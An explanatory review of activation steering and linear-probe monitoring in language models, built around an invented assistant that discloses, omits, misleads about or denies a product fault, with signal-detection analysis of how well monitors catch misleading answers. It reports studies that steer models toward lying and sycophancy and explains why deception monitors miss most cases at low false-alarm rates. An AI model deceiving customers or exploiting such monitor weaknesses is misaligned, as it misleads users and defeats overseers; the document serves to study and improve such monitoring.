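# Steering language models between similar and dissimilar behaviors: discriminability, false alarms and entanglement

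## How a model's behavior is steered and monitored through its activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes, without retraining it, by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Activation monitoring reads these numbers to judge what the model is doing. Both techniques depend on the empirical finding that many behaviors, including refusing a request and answering truthfully, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of activations. Some behaviors lie much closer to their alternatives than others do, and dishonesty is useful for studying this because it comes in degrees.

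For example, an assistant selling a cordless vacuum cleaner might be told in its instructions that the battery usually fails after about a year. If a customer asks whether the vacuum has any faults, the assistant can disclose this one ("Yes, the battery tends to fail after a year or so"). It can omit the fault and talk about the suction and low noise. It can give a true but misleading answer ("Every battery passes a test before it leaves the factory"). Or it can deny the fault ("No, none that we know of").

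The vacuum example is invented, but Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) simulated a very similar situation in *Can LLMs Lie?*. A language model was told a product's advantages and limitations, then played a salesperson talking to a simulated buyer for three rounds. It received one score for honesty and another for sales. They distinguish lies by commission, which state something false, from lies by omission, which leave out something important without stating a falsehood. In the vacuum example, the denial is plainly a lie by commission, and the silence about the battery is a lie by omission. The factory-test answer fits neither label well, because every word of it is true but it still leaves the customer with a false belief.

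Is it easier or harder to steer a model from disclosure to omission, or to the misleading answer, than to denial? Is that shift easier or harder to detect? These questions need separate answers because causing a behavior and detecting it are different operations on the model, even when both use the same numbers.

### Layers and activations

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers and a list of 2,304 numbers per token, according to Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it:

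h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's list after layer l, called its activation at that layer. The term a(l) comes from the layer's attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m(l) comes from its feed-forward block, which works only on that token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, chooses one, and repeats the process.

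Steering is possible because the list is a running total, so anything someone adds to it at layer 13 feeds into every later layer. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with 2,304 axes. The difference between two activations is then an arrow with a direction and a length, and steering moves the point along an arrow.

Some layers are more useful for this than others. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, plotted activations from Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. Examples of a behavior and examples of its opposite became separate only about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, the split appeared abruptly at layer 10 of the 7-billion-parameter model.

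### Making a steering vector

Contrastive activation addition, the method in that paper, is simple enough to go through step by step.

Researchers build the vector from pairs of prompts. They take questions with two answer options, A and B, one showing the behavior and the other its opposite. Each question yields two prompts that are identical except for the answer letter at the end. In the vacuum example, the question might describe the customer's query, with disclosure as option A and denial as option B. If denial is the target, the prompt ending in B is the positive example. The letter that matches the target behavior has to vary from question to question, or the vector could capture only the difference between "A" and "B".

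Next they run the model on every prompt and record the activation at one chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. Within each pair they subtract the negative example's activation from the positive one's, and they average these differences over all N pairs:

steering vector = (1/N) × sum of [activation with positive answer − activation with negative answer]

In a made-up example, each activation has only two numbers. For one customer's question, the denial gives (3, 1) and the disclosure gives (1, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). For another question, the denial gives (6, 5) and the disclosure gives (4, 4), so the difference is (2, 1). The average of the two differences is (2, 0). Subtracting removes what the two answers to a question share, including the question itself, and averaging removes what is peculiar to one pair.

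Computing a reliable steering vector from real activations takes far more than two pairs of examples. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied widely from draw to draw. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different draws pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

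The last step is to scale the vector and add it while the model writes:

new activation = old activation + steering strength × steering vector

In the invented example, a steering strength of 0.5 moves an activation of (1, 3) to (2, 3). A negative strength moves it the other way, toward disclosure. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They chose the layer by trying all of them. Steering had the largest effect at or near layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They limited the strength because large values made the text visibly worse.

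Activation addition adds the same vector to the model's activations whatever the model was about to write. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, count this as one of the method's major limitations. An assistant about to deny a fault gets the same push as one about to disclose it, so the steering strength alone does not determine how much of the behavior appears.

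Still, the method often works. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer that matched each behavior, over 50 questions not used to build the vector. For hallucination, the invention of facts, the probability was 0.54 without steering, 0.78 at strength 1 and 0.42 at strength −1. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the probability changed little, and adding the vector slightly lowered it, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 at strength 1. At strength −1 it was 0.56.

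Steering can also change how honest a model is. Huan and colleagues built their vectors from 200 pairs of prompts that called for truthful or untruthful statements, using principal component analysis, which finds the main direction along which the differences vary. They then steered layers 10 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, while the prompt told it to lie. The share of honest answers rose from 20% to 60%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. The effect is substantial given the explicit instruction to lie, though 40% of the answers were still dishonest at the strength tested. The experiment concerned open falsehood, which corresponds to denying the battery fault, and did not test steering between disclosure and the factory-test answer.

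### Reading a direction with a probe

A monitor can use a direction without adding anything to the model. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and sums the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Developers fit the weights w on labeled examples, such as activations from disclosures and denials, so that denials score high and disclosures score low. They then set a criterion, and the monitor flags any answer that scores above it. The weights form a direction in the same space as the steering vector.

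A steering vector can also serve as the weights of a detector. Panickssery and colleagues compared their refusal vector with the activations of individual tokens in a reply that declined to hack a friend's Instagram account. The words "I cannot help" scored positive, and the words describing the hack scored negative. However, a direction that detects a behavior well often cannot be used to steer it.

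A linear model can put large weights on channels that don't contain the signal it is used to read. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using an example with two channels. The first channel carries the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second carries only the disturbance. The best way to read the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, which means weights of 1 and −1. The second channel therefore gets as large a weight as the first, even though it contains none of the signal.

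Suppose that in the vacuum example, one number in the activation rises both when the assistant denies the fault and when its tone turns enthusiastic, while a second number rises only with enthusiasm. The best probe for denial has weights (1, −1). But denial changes only the first number, so the push that imitates denial is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights also lowers the second number, which interferes with the assistant's tone.

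Haufe and colleagues give a second case in which the mismatch is larger. Two groups differ, on average, only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier then gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This raises the correlation between score and group from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92. In general, when both classes spread in the same way, the two directions are

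best probe ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

steering vector = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes, and Σ, the covariance, records how much the numbers vary within a class and how they vary together. The probe discounts directions in which examples of the same class already differ a lot from one another. The steering vector takes no account of that spread.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap in three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They built a series of directions running from a regularized version of the best probe to the plain difference in averages, and tested each for both probing and steering. They scaled each steering push so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC (the chance that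 a random positive example scores above a random negative one) of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in averages. The steering results depended on the behavior. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in averages did, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

Galeone and colleagues report a starker case in Gemma 2-2B. They asked the model about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a probe distinguished the two kinds of question without error. But when they added the difference between the average activations for invented and real places to the model's activations, the model refused less and fabricated more. That direction was almost perpendicular to the one they used to produce refusals, with a cosine similarity of −0.06. Their vector contrasts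 two kinds of question, whereas contrastive activation addition contrasts two kinds of answer to the same question, so the result doesn't directly test that method. It is still evidence against assuming that a direction that detects a property can also be used to steer the model's behavior. In the vacuum example, a probe might detect that the product has a fault, but adding the probe's direction to the activations might still not make the model disclose it.

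One direction can also serve both roles. Whenever Galeone and colleagues asked the same model for JSON, a data format, it wrapped its output in formatting marks. A direction they read off the model's output weights separated wrapped from clean output and, when added, removed the marks every time, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. A direction computed from the activations was nearly perpendicular to it, so even this favorable case depends on how one builds the vector.

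### Uneven results: the findings of 2024

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviors and reported mostly averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 40 datasets and examined its effect on individual inputs. The datasets used multiple-choice questions about personality traits, political and ethical views, and attitudes that matter for safety, such as a wish to avoid being shut down. For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's raw score for the other answer from its raw score for the answer showing the behavior. They measured this difference at steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called the line's slope steerability. Braun and colleagues later adopted a wider sense of the word that also covers how consistently the inputs respond.

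The slopes differed greatly between behaviors. Willingness to accept a change of goals was among the easiest to steer, narcissism and willingness to use force for good ends were among the hardest, and many behaviors hardly responded at all. The slopes also varied widely between inputs within every dataset. Some were below zero, which means that the vector made the target answer less likely for those inputs. In many of the datasets with low steerability, this happened for almost half of the inputs.

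Tan and colleagues searched the layers again for the datasets where steering worked worst and nearly always found the same best layer, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the weak results. The pattern also held across models. Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat differ in size, design and training data, but the order of behaviors by steerability was similar in both, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Changing the instructions in the prompt lowered steerability on average, but behaviors that steered well before the change tended to steer well after it.

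Braun and colleagues repeated the measurement on 36 of these behaviors in Llama 2, using seven ways of writing the paired prompts. The vectors from all seven moved the model in the intended direction on average, but moved it the wrong way on about a third of inputs. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. At the overall rate, a vector that makes the vacuum seller more likely to deny the fault on average would make it less likely to deny it to about one customer in three.

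## What it means for two behaviors to be similar

Steering may work poorly for some behaviors because they are too similar to their alternatives, or too different from them. Testing either idea requires measuring how similar two behaviors are, which researchers do in at least four ways. They ask people to judge the similarity, compare the text the model writes, measure the distance between average activations, or measure the angle between steering vectors. These measures can give different results for the same pair of answers.

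### Human judgment and output text

How similar people judge two behaviors to be depends on the dimension they have in mind. In the vacuum example, someone who cares whether the words are true will say the factory-test answer is more like the disclosure, while someone who cares what the customer ends up believing will say it is more like the denial.

In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave people and two Gemma 2 models a reference object and two others, and asked which of the two was more like the reference in size, or in kind (plant or man-made). If the reference was an orange, a tennis ball would match in size and a watermelon in kind. The researchers used 46 roughly round objects, chosen so that the right answer for size was always the wrong one for kind.

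They compared four ways of steering a model toward the requested dimension:

- **Prompting:** they named the dimension in the prompt, with or without worked examples.
- **Task vectors:** they took an activation from the end of a prompt full of worked examples and inserted it into a prompt that had none.
- **Difference in averages:** they built a steering vector from prompts for the two dimensions and added it.
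- **Sparse autoencoder features:** they used a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, few of them active at once, and added the direction of the most active one. They tested this only on the smaller model.

Prompting gave the most accurate answers. The researchers also used at least 2,500 judgments per method to map the objects, placing those judged similar close together, and compared the results with maps made from human judgments. No method matched the human maps well, and the matches for size were the weakest. When the prompt named no dimension, the model's map had a squared correlation of 0.50 with the human map for kind and 0.02 with the one for size. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that people judging size are still influenced by kind, whereas a well-prompted model need not be.

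Both sets of maps come from answers about objects, so the study does not compare human judgments with activations or examine behaviors. It shows that a model can be accurate on a named dimension while its overall pattern of similarities differs from the human one. A model that reliably sorts true statements from false ones might still group the factory-test answer with different answers than people would.

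Text similarity is easier to compute. One simple measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items in both. The disclosure ("Yes, the battery tends to fail after a year or so") and the factory-test answer ("Every battery passes a test before it leaves the factory") share three of their 18 distinct words ("the", "a" and "battery"), so their index is 0.17. The denial ("No, none that we know of") shares no words with either. By this measure, the misleading factory-test answer is closer to the disclosure than the denial is, but only because of those three words. Adding "never" to a sentence can reverse its meaning but barely change the index.

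More sophisticated measures turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the lists. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) checks this approach against human ratings of pairs of model responses. People's overall similarity ratings mostly followed meaning, with a correlation of 0.71 after controlling for form. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.42 with human judgments of meaning. So even a text measure designed to capture meaning can't simply replace human judgment.

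### Distances and angles between activations

The other two measures use the model's activations. The distance between honest and misleading answers is the length of the arrow between their average activations, μ:

distance = ‖μ(misleading) − μ(honest)‖

The angle compares two such arrows. If v₁ runs from honest to misleading and v₂ from honest to lying, then

cosine similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

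where v₁ · v₂ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores their lengths and counts all dimensions equally, unlike Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes account of how much the data vary along each direction.

Here is an invented example in which each activation has two numbers:

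| Kind of answer | Average activation | Arrow from honest | Distance from honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 6) | – | 0 |
| Misleading | (4, 10) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Lying | (13, 1) | (12, −5) | 13 |

Misleading answers are much closer to honest ones than lies are, but the two arrows have a cosine similarity of (3 × 12 − 4 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. If these were the real averages, a weak dose of the lying vector would not produce a misleading answer. Adding the vector to the honest average, at any strength, would leave it at least 4.8 from the misleading average, barely closer than the original 5.

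The angle also depends on where the arrows start. If they start from lying, with the same three averages, the arrow to honest is (−12, 5), the arrow to misleading is (−9, 9), and their cosine similarity is 0.92. Cosine similarity therefore compares two changes in behavior, each measured from some baseline, and the baseline can matter as much as the behaviors.

### Measured angles and shared neurons

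In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues studied models trained to reason at length before answering. The behaviors were steps in a chain of reasoning, such as backtracking (abandoning one approach for another) and expressing uncertainty. GPT-4o labeled the steps in 500 chains of reasoning. For each behavior, the researchers subtracted the average activation over the full dataset from the average for that behavior.

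The cosine similarities among five of these vectors ranged from 0.08 to 0.68 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.23 to 0.78 in a 14-billion-parameter one. In both models, the closest pair was uncertainty and backtracking, which makes sense because expressions of doubt often come before a change of approach. The next closest pair was backtracking and deduction, with similarities of 0.56 and 0.70. This is harder to explain by meaning, since deduction is drawing conclusions within the current approach.

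Every pair of directions had positive similarity in both models. The shared baseline may be partly responsible, because if the dataset average lies to one side of all the behaviors, every arrow from it points partly the same way. Venhoff and colleagues cite their steering results to conclude that uncertainty and backtracking are fundamentally different mechanisms despite their similar directions. But these results mainly show that each vector changes its own behavior. Distinguishing the two mechanisms would require measuring how much the uncertainty vector changes backtracking and how much the backtracking vector changes uncertainty.

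We can also compare interventions by whether they act on the same parts of the model. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) developed a method that steers by adjusting a small set of neurons, each of which contributes one number to the model's computation. They applied it to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, choosing 256 neurons for each concept, and kept 150 text concepts for which steering worked well. They then used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between each pair of neuron sets, and grouped the concepts by that overlap.

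This produced 26 clusters covering 135 of the concepts. Ernst and colleagues judge most of the clusters coherent in meaning, with themes such as personal struggles, science and informal speech. The method chose neurons only for their ability to produce a concept, so the grouping by meaning is a real finding. The grouping is loose, though, and one cluster contains real estate, past-tense verbs, security terms and hadron physics.

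Much of the overlap is unrelated to any particular concept. The researchers found 81 neurons that appeared in more than 80% of the interventions. Two sets of 256 neurons that shared only those 81 would have a Jaccard index of 81/431, or 0.19. Only overlap beyond these 81 neurons is evidence of related meaning.

### Does a small angle mean similar behavior?

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.6 is high depends on how closely a vector matches another version of itself. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) makes this comparison for emotions in a speech model, building each emotion's direction from five speakers and comparing it with directions built from five others. Anger had a similarity of 0.65 to itself and 0.60 to surprise. For happiness, the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. Sadness's similarity to itself was 0.58 higher than its similarity to the closest other emotion.

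These margins separated the emotions that steering could reliably produce from those it could not, so here the angles did carry information about behavior. However, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared when the directions came from different speakers. A comparable check for the vacuum seller would be to build the denial vector from one set of products and the misleading vector from another.

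Angles also change from layer to layer. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared genuine agreement, in which a model agrees with a correct claim, with sycophantic agreement, in which it agrees with a claim it knows to be wrong. An example of sycophantic agreement is a model that answers 18 − 12 correctly under neutral prompting but agrees with a user who says the answer is 5. In both kinds of agreement the model repeats the user's answer, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text alone.

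In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered after layer 30. Steering began to affect the two behaviors separately at around layer 20. At the highest strength tested, steering with the sycophancy vector increased sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement nearly unchanged. Measuring cosine similarity only at an early layer would have made the two look like the same behavior.

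A wide angle between two behaviors does not guarantee that a given vector will affect them differently. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether it agreed with each of two opposite opinions, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". Agreeing with both is a sign of sycophancy. Buchan then compared the model's activations for sycophantic agreement with those for agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round. The two sets varied along largely different directions. Their alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. Some of the difference may come from the topics, since the sycophantic cases were mostly about everyday preferences and the factual ones about science and history.

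Buchan built one steering vector from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing. It had an equal component along both sets of directions, and it reduced agreement by 89% on the sycophantic topics and 14% on the correct facts. Vennemeyer and colleagues built a separate vector for each kind of agreement, so the two results are compatible. Buchan's result means that the angle between two behaviors is not enough to predict what steering will do. The angle between each behavior and the added vector also matters, but it doesn't explain the gap between 89% and 14%.

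### Why different vectors can produce the same output

The angle between two steering vectors doesn't establish how similar their effects are, and even vectors separated by a large angle may produce similar behavior. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that one cannot tell from a model's outputs which steering vector produced them. A quantity is non-identifiable when several values of it would lead to the same observations.

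Before choosing a token, the model gives every possible token a raw score. For a small push, the change in these scores is approximately

change in scores ≈ steering strength × J × v

where v is the steering vector and J, the Jacobian, records how strongly each score responds to each number in the activation. Suppose that some direction v₀ affects no score at all, so that J × v₀ = 0. Then v and v + v₀ produce the same change, and so does v plus any multiple of v₀. Directions like v₀ make up the null space of J.

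In an invented example, an activation has three numbers, and the output depends only on the score for denial, which is the sum of the first two. Adding (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) or (1, 1, 5) raises the score by 2, even though the first two vectors are perpendicular. An observer who sees only the output cannot tell which vector someone added.

The argument holds wherever there is a null space. The size of the null space in a real model is harder to establish, because a model has far more output scores than numbers in an activation, and every direction could affect at least one score. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated it indirectly by counting the directions along which activations varied over 200 prompts, and found about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But 200 activations can span at most 200 directions, so the count was bound to be small compared with 4,096. A direction along which activations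 rarely vary may also affect the output when someone pushes along it, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and effect on the output.

Their behavioral tests covered five traits, including truthfulness and politeness, in two models. In one test they added a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector, and the trait scores of the outputs barely changed. This is weak evidence because the original vector was still being applied. A more demanding test compared two vectors for the same trait, one from the difference in averages and one from principal component analysis. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the average trait scores they produced differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, and the comparison did not include an unsteered baseline.

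The raw scores for the next token are less favorable to the claim. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the steering vector shifted these scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length shifted them by a further 40.9. The authors stress that adding the perpendicular vector shifts the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one, with ratios of 0.67 to 0.73 in the Qwen model. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one does, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 from distance alone. In the Llama model the ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68. Together, the experiments support the claim that different vectors can have similar effects on one trait, but they don't show that the vectors have the same effect on everything the model writes.

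A 2024 experiment anticipated this work. A researcher started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, respond in computer code even when the request had nothing to do with programming. The researcher then used optimization to search for new vectors that had the same effect on a later layer but were perpendicular to the original and to one another. Hundreds of these also made the model write code. They were much longer than the original and stopped working when scaled down to its length.

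The cause is unclear, but one proposed explanation is that each vector has a small component along a single effective direction, much as (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) both have a component along (1, 1, 0). The component can't be large for every vector, because the squared cosine similarities between any one direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. For 800 vectors, the typical cosine similarity is therefore no more than about 0.035.

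Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, because both of their vectors clearly worked. They built a confidence vector from cases in which a model rated its confidence in an answer as high or low on a scale from 0 to 9. They built a commitment vector from the difference between answers the model settled on and answers it later reconsidered. Near the layers where the confidence vector worked best, the cosine similarity between the two vectors averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122.

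The table gives the difference between steering up and steering down, with each vector at its best layer.

| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence vector | Backtracking probability, commitment vector | Stated confidence, confidence vector | Stated confidence, commitment vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

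The two vectors have nearly the same effect on backtracking, but not on stated confidence. Vectors that look equivalent on one behavior can therefore differ on another.

The near-zero cosine similarity also contrasts with the 0.68 and 0.78 that Venhoff and colleagues found for uncertainty and backtracking, which seem to be much the same pair of behaviors. The two studies used different models and different methods. Venhoff and colleagues took activations from labeled steps in the reasoning and measured both behaviors from one baseline. Cheng and colleagues took them from different positions in the text and used a separate contrast for each vector. A cosine similarity between two behaviors means little without a description of how the vectors were built.

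### Which measure suits which question

A monitor can tell disclosures from misleading answers more easily when their average activations are far apart relative to the spread within each kind of answer. Wording is a poor guide to this separation, as the two kinds of agreement show. The distance between the averages also affects how far steering has to move the model, but the output text matters here too, because a small change in activations may produce a large change in what the customer reads.

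Angles between vectors are more relevant to whether a detector or steering vector built for denial also works for misleading answers. The comparison is fair only if both vectors come from the same layer and use the same baseline. Researchers can at most use an angle to predict spillover, meaning a change in a behavior that was not the target, and they still have to measure the output.

All of these measurements require human judgment first. Only someone who knows about the battery and considers what the customer will believe can label the factory-test answer misleading. People also have to decide which harmless answers are similar enough to it to test a monitor fairly for false alarms.

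## Measuring how well two behaviors can be told apart

Psychophysics, the study of how physical differences relate to perceived ones, developed ways to measure how well people can tell two things apart. Experimenters can't see what someone perceives when comparing two weights, so they vary the difference in weight and count the correct answers. The same method can measure how well a probe, a language model or a person reading the model's output tells two behaviors apart.

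### Just-noticeable differences and Weber's law

The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest difference in a stimulus that a person can perceive. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) describes a standard way to measure it. Experimenters run many trials at each of several fixed differences and plot the share of correct answers against the size of the difference. This curve, the psychometric function, usually rises gradually, so experimenters have to choose which point on it counts as noticeable. When there are two possible answers, they often choose 75% correct, halfway between guessing (50%) and a perfect score.

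Weber's law says that the JND is a constant proportion of the stimulus:

ΔS / S = k

Here S is the size of the stimulus, ΔS is the JND and k is the Weber fraction. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026), a study of how people read charts, gives fractions of 2% to 8% for spatial and color properties. At 2%, a person can just tell a 102-millimeter line from a 100-millimeter one, but would need a 510-millimeter line to notice a difference from a 500-millimeter one.

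These measures are easy to apply to a model when the stimulus has a numerical scale. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) reports on an image model that compared the strength of correlation in pairs of charts. The researchers used the model to simulate 100 participants and computed each one's 75% threshold. The thresholds closely followed human averages, and both shrank as the correlation increased.

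Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, gave two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each in five different sentences, and measured the distances between the resulting activations. At all 16 layers in the upper half of both models, these distances followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms more closely than the difference between the numbers themselves. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. An observer would obey Weber's law if its readings were equally noisy everywhere on such a scale.

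The models' answers matched this prediction only in part. Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy was 75% when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5%, and 89% when it was three times as large. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, which is within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. A Qwen model that Cacioli added later had a fraction of 0.18 and an even wider interval. Mistral's fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

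Llama fits Weber's law less well than its Weber fraction suggests. On a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 3 is six times as large as a ratio of 1.2. An observer with normally distributed noise who is right 75% of the time at a ratio of 1.2 should almost never be wrong at a ratio of 3. Llama was wrong on 11% of the pairs at that ratio, so some of its errors probably had another source, such as misreading the expressions.

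Cacioli found the same logarithmic spacing for durations and distances, but both models answered at chance in those domains. The mixed units may explain this, because the activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were not close together. Cacioli planned a version with a single unit but did not run it. In another test, Cacioli pushed Llama's activations along the direction that tracked a number's size. This changed the answers about four times as much as random directions did at layer 5, but only 1.2 times as much at layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest. The test covered one direction per layer, so layer 23 might affect the answer in some other way. Even so, orderly distances between activations don't guarantee that the model's answers depend on them.

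Honesty has no numerical scale as length does, so researchers can't test Weber's law directly on these behaviors. They can't say, for example, that the factory-test answer is twice as misleading as silence about the battery. But they can measure how often an observer tells the answers apart.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The share of correct answers mixes an observer's ability to tell two things apart with its readiness to say "yes". Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each case gives the observer a score, and that the observer says "yes" when the score exceeds a criterion. For a monitor that flags misleading answers, the hit rate H is the share of misleading answers it flags, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of honest answers it flags. Then

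d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.16) is about −1, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The discriminability d', also called sensitivity, is the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of the two classes. The value c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a positive c means the observer is reluctant to say "yes".

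Suppose one monitor flags 84% of misleading answers and 16% of honest ones, which gives a d' of 2 and a c of 0. A second monitor flags 50% of misleading answers and 2.3% of honest ones, which gives the same d' but a c of 1. With equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the first monitor is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, although they separate the answers equally well.

AUROC, the chance that a random misleading answer scores above a random honest one, does not depend on the criterion at all. To derive it from d', suppose that honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and misleading scores one with mean d' and the same standard deviation. Draw one score of each kind and subtract the honest one from the misleading one. The result has mean d' and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The chance that it is above zero is

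AUROC = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ, the inverse of z, gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. Choosing the higher of two scores is the same task as choosing the longer of two lines. A JND set at 75% correct therefore corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75, or a d' of about 0.95.

The same assumptions give the hit rate at any false-alarm rate:

H = Φ(d' + z(FA))

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, z(FA) is −2.33, so a d' of 1 gives a hit rate of Φ(−1.33), or 9%. The values in the table are calculated, not measured.

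| d' | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |

Even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 would miss more than six in ten misleading answers at a 1% false alarm rate. Monitors often have to run at false alarm rates this low or lower, because the behavior they look for is rare.

These figures also assume that both classes have the same spread, and language model scores can violate this assumption badly. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asked three models factual questions and scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. The scores of correct answers varied more than those of incorrect ones in every condition. The ratio of the smaller spread to the larger, estimated from the hit and false-alarm rates at many criteria, ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. In studies of human recognition memory, this ratio is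 typically about 0.80.

A ratio of 0.6 between the spreads of the two classes' scores is enough to make AUROC a poor guide to performance at low false-alarm rates. At an AUROC of 0.76, for example, the hit rate at 1% false alarms is 28% if misleading answers have the larger spread, but only 0.6% if honest answers do. Anyone who needs to know how a monitor performs at a low false-alarm rate therefore has to measure it at that rate.

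### Who is the observer?

The d' between two behaviors depends on who or what is telling them apart. An external probe and the model's own later layers receive the same activations but may use them differently, while a person sees only the finished text.

For the best linear probe, d' comes from the distance between the average activations, with each dimension measured in units of its own spread. If the numbers in the activation vary independently of one another,

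d' = √[(Δ₁/σ₁)² + (Δ₂/σ₂)² + …]

where Δ is the difference between the two averages in one dimension and σ is the standard deviation within each class. When the numbers vary together, the covariance Σ takes the place of the separate spreads. In the earlier invented example with two-number activations, the arrow from honest to misleading answers was (3, 4), a distance of 5. If the standard deviations are 3 and 4, d' is √2 and AUROC is 0.84. If the first standard deviation is 1 instead of 3, the distance is still 5, but d' is 3.2 and AUROC is 0.99.

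The model's later layers need not come close to this optimum. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, asked whether a model can report that someone has added a steering vector to its activations. They derive the signal-to-noise ratio available to the best linear detector:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. This is the same quantity as the d' above, with αv as the difference between the averages. Before fine-tuning, seven models reported the vector in at most 8% of cases. After fine-tuning on 500 concepts, their detection rate on 121 other concepts rose to between 43% and 95.5%, with no false alarms when no vector was added.

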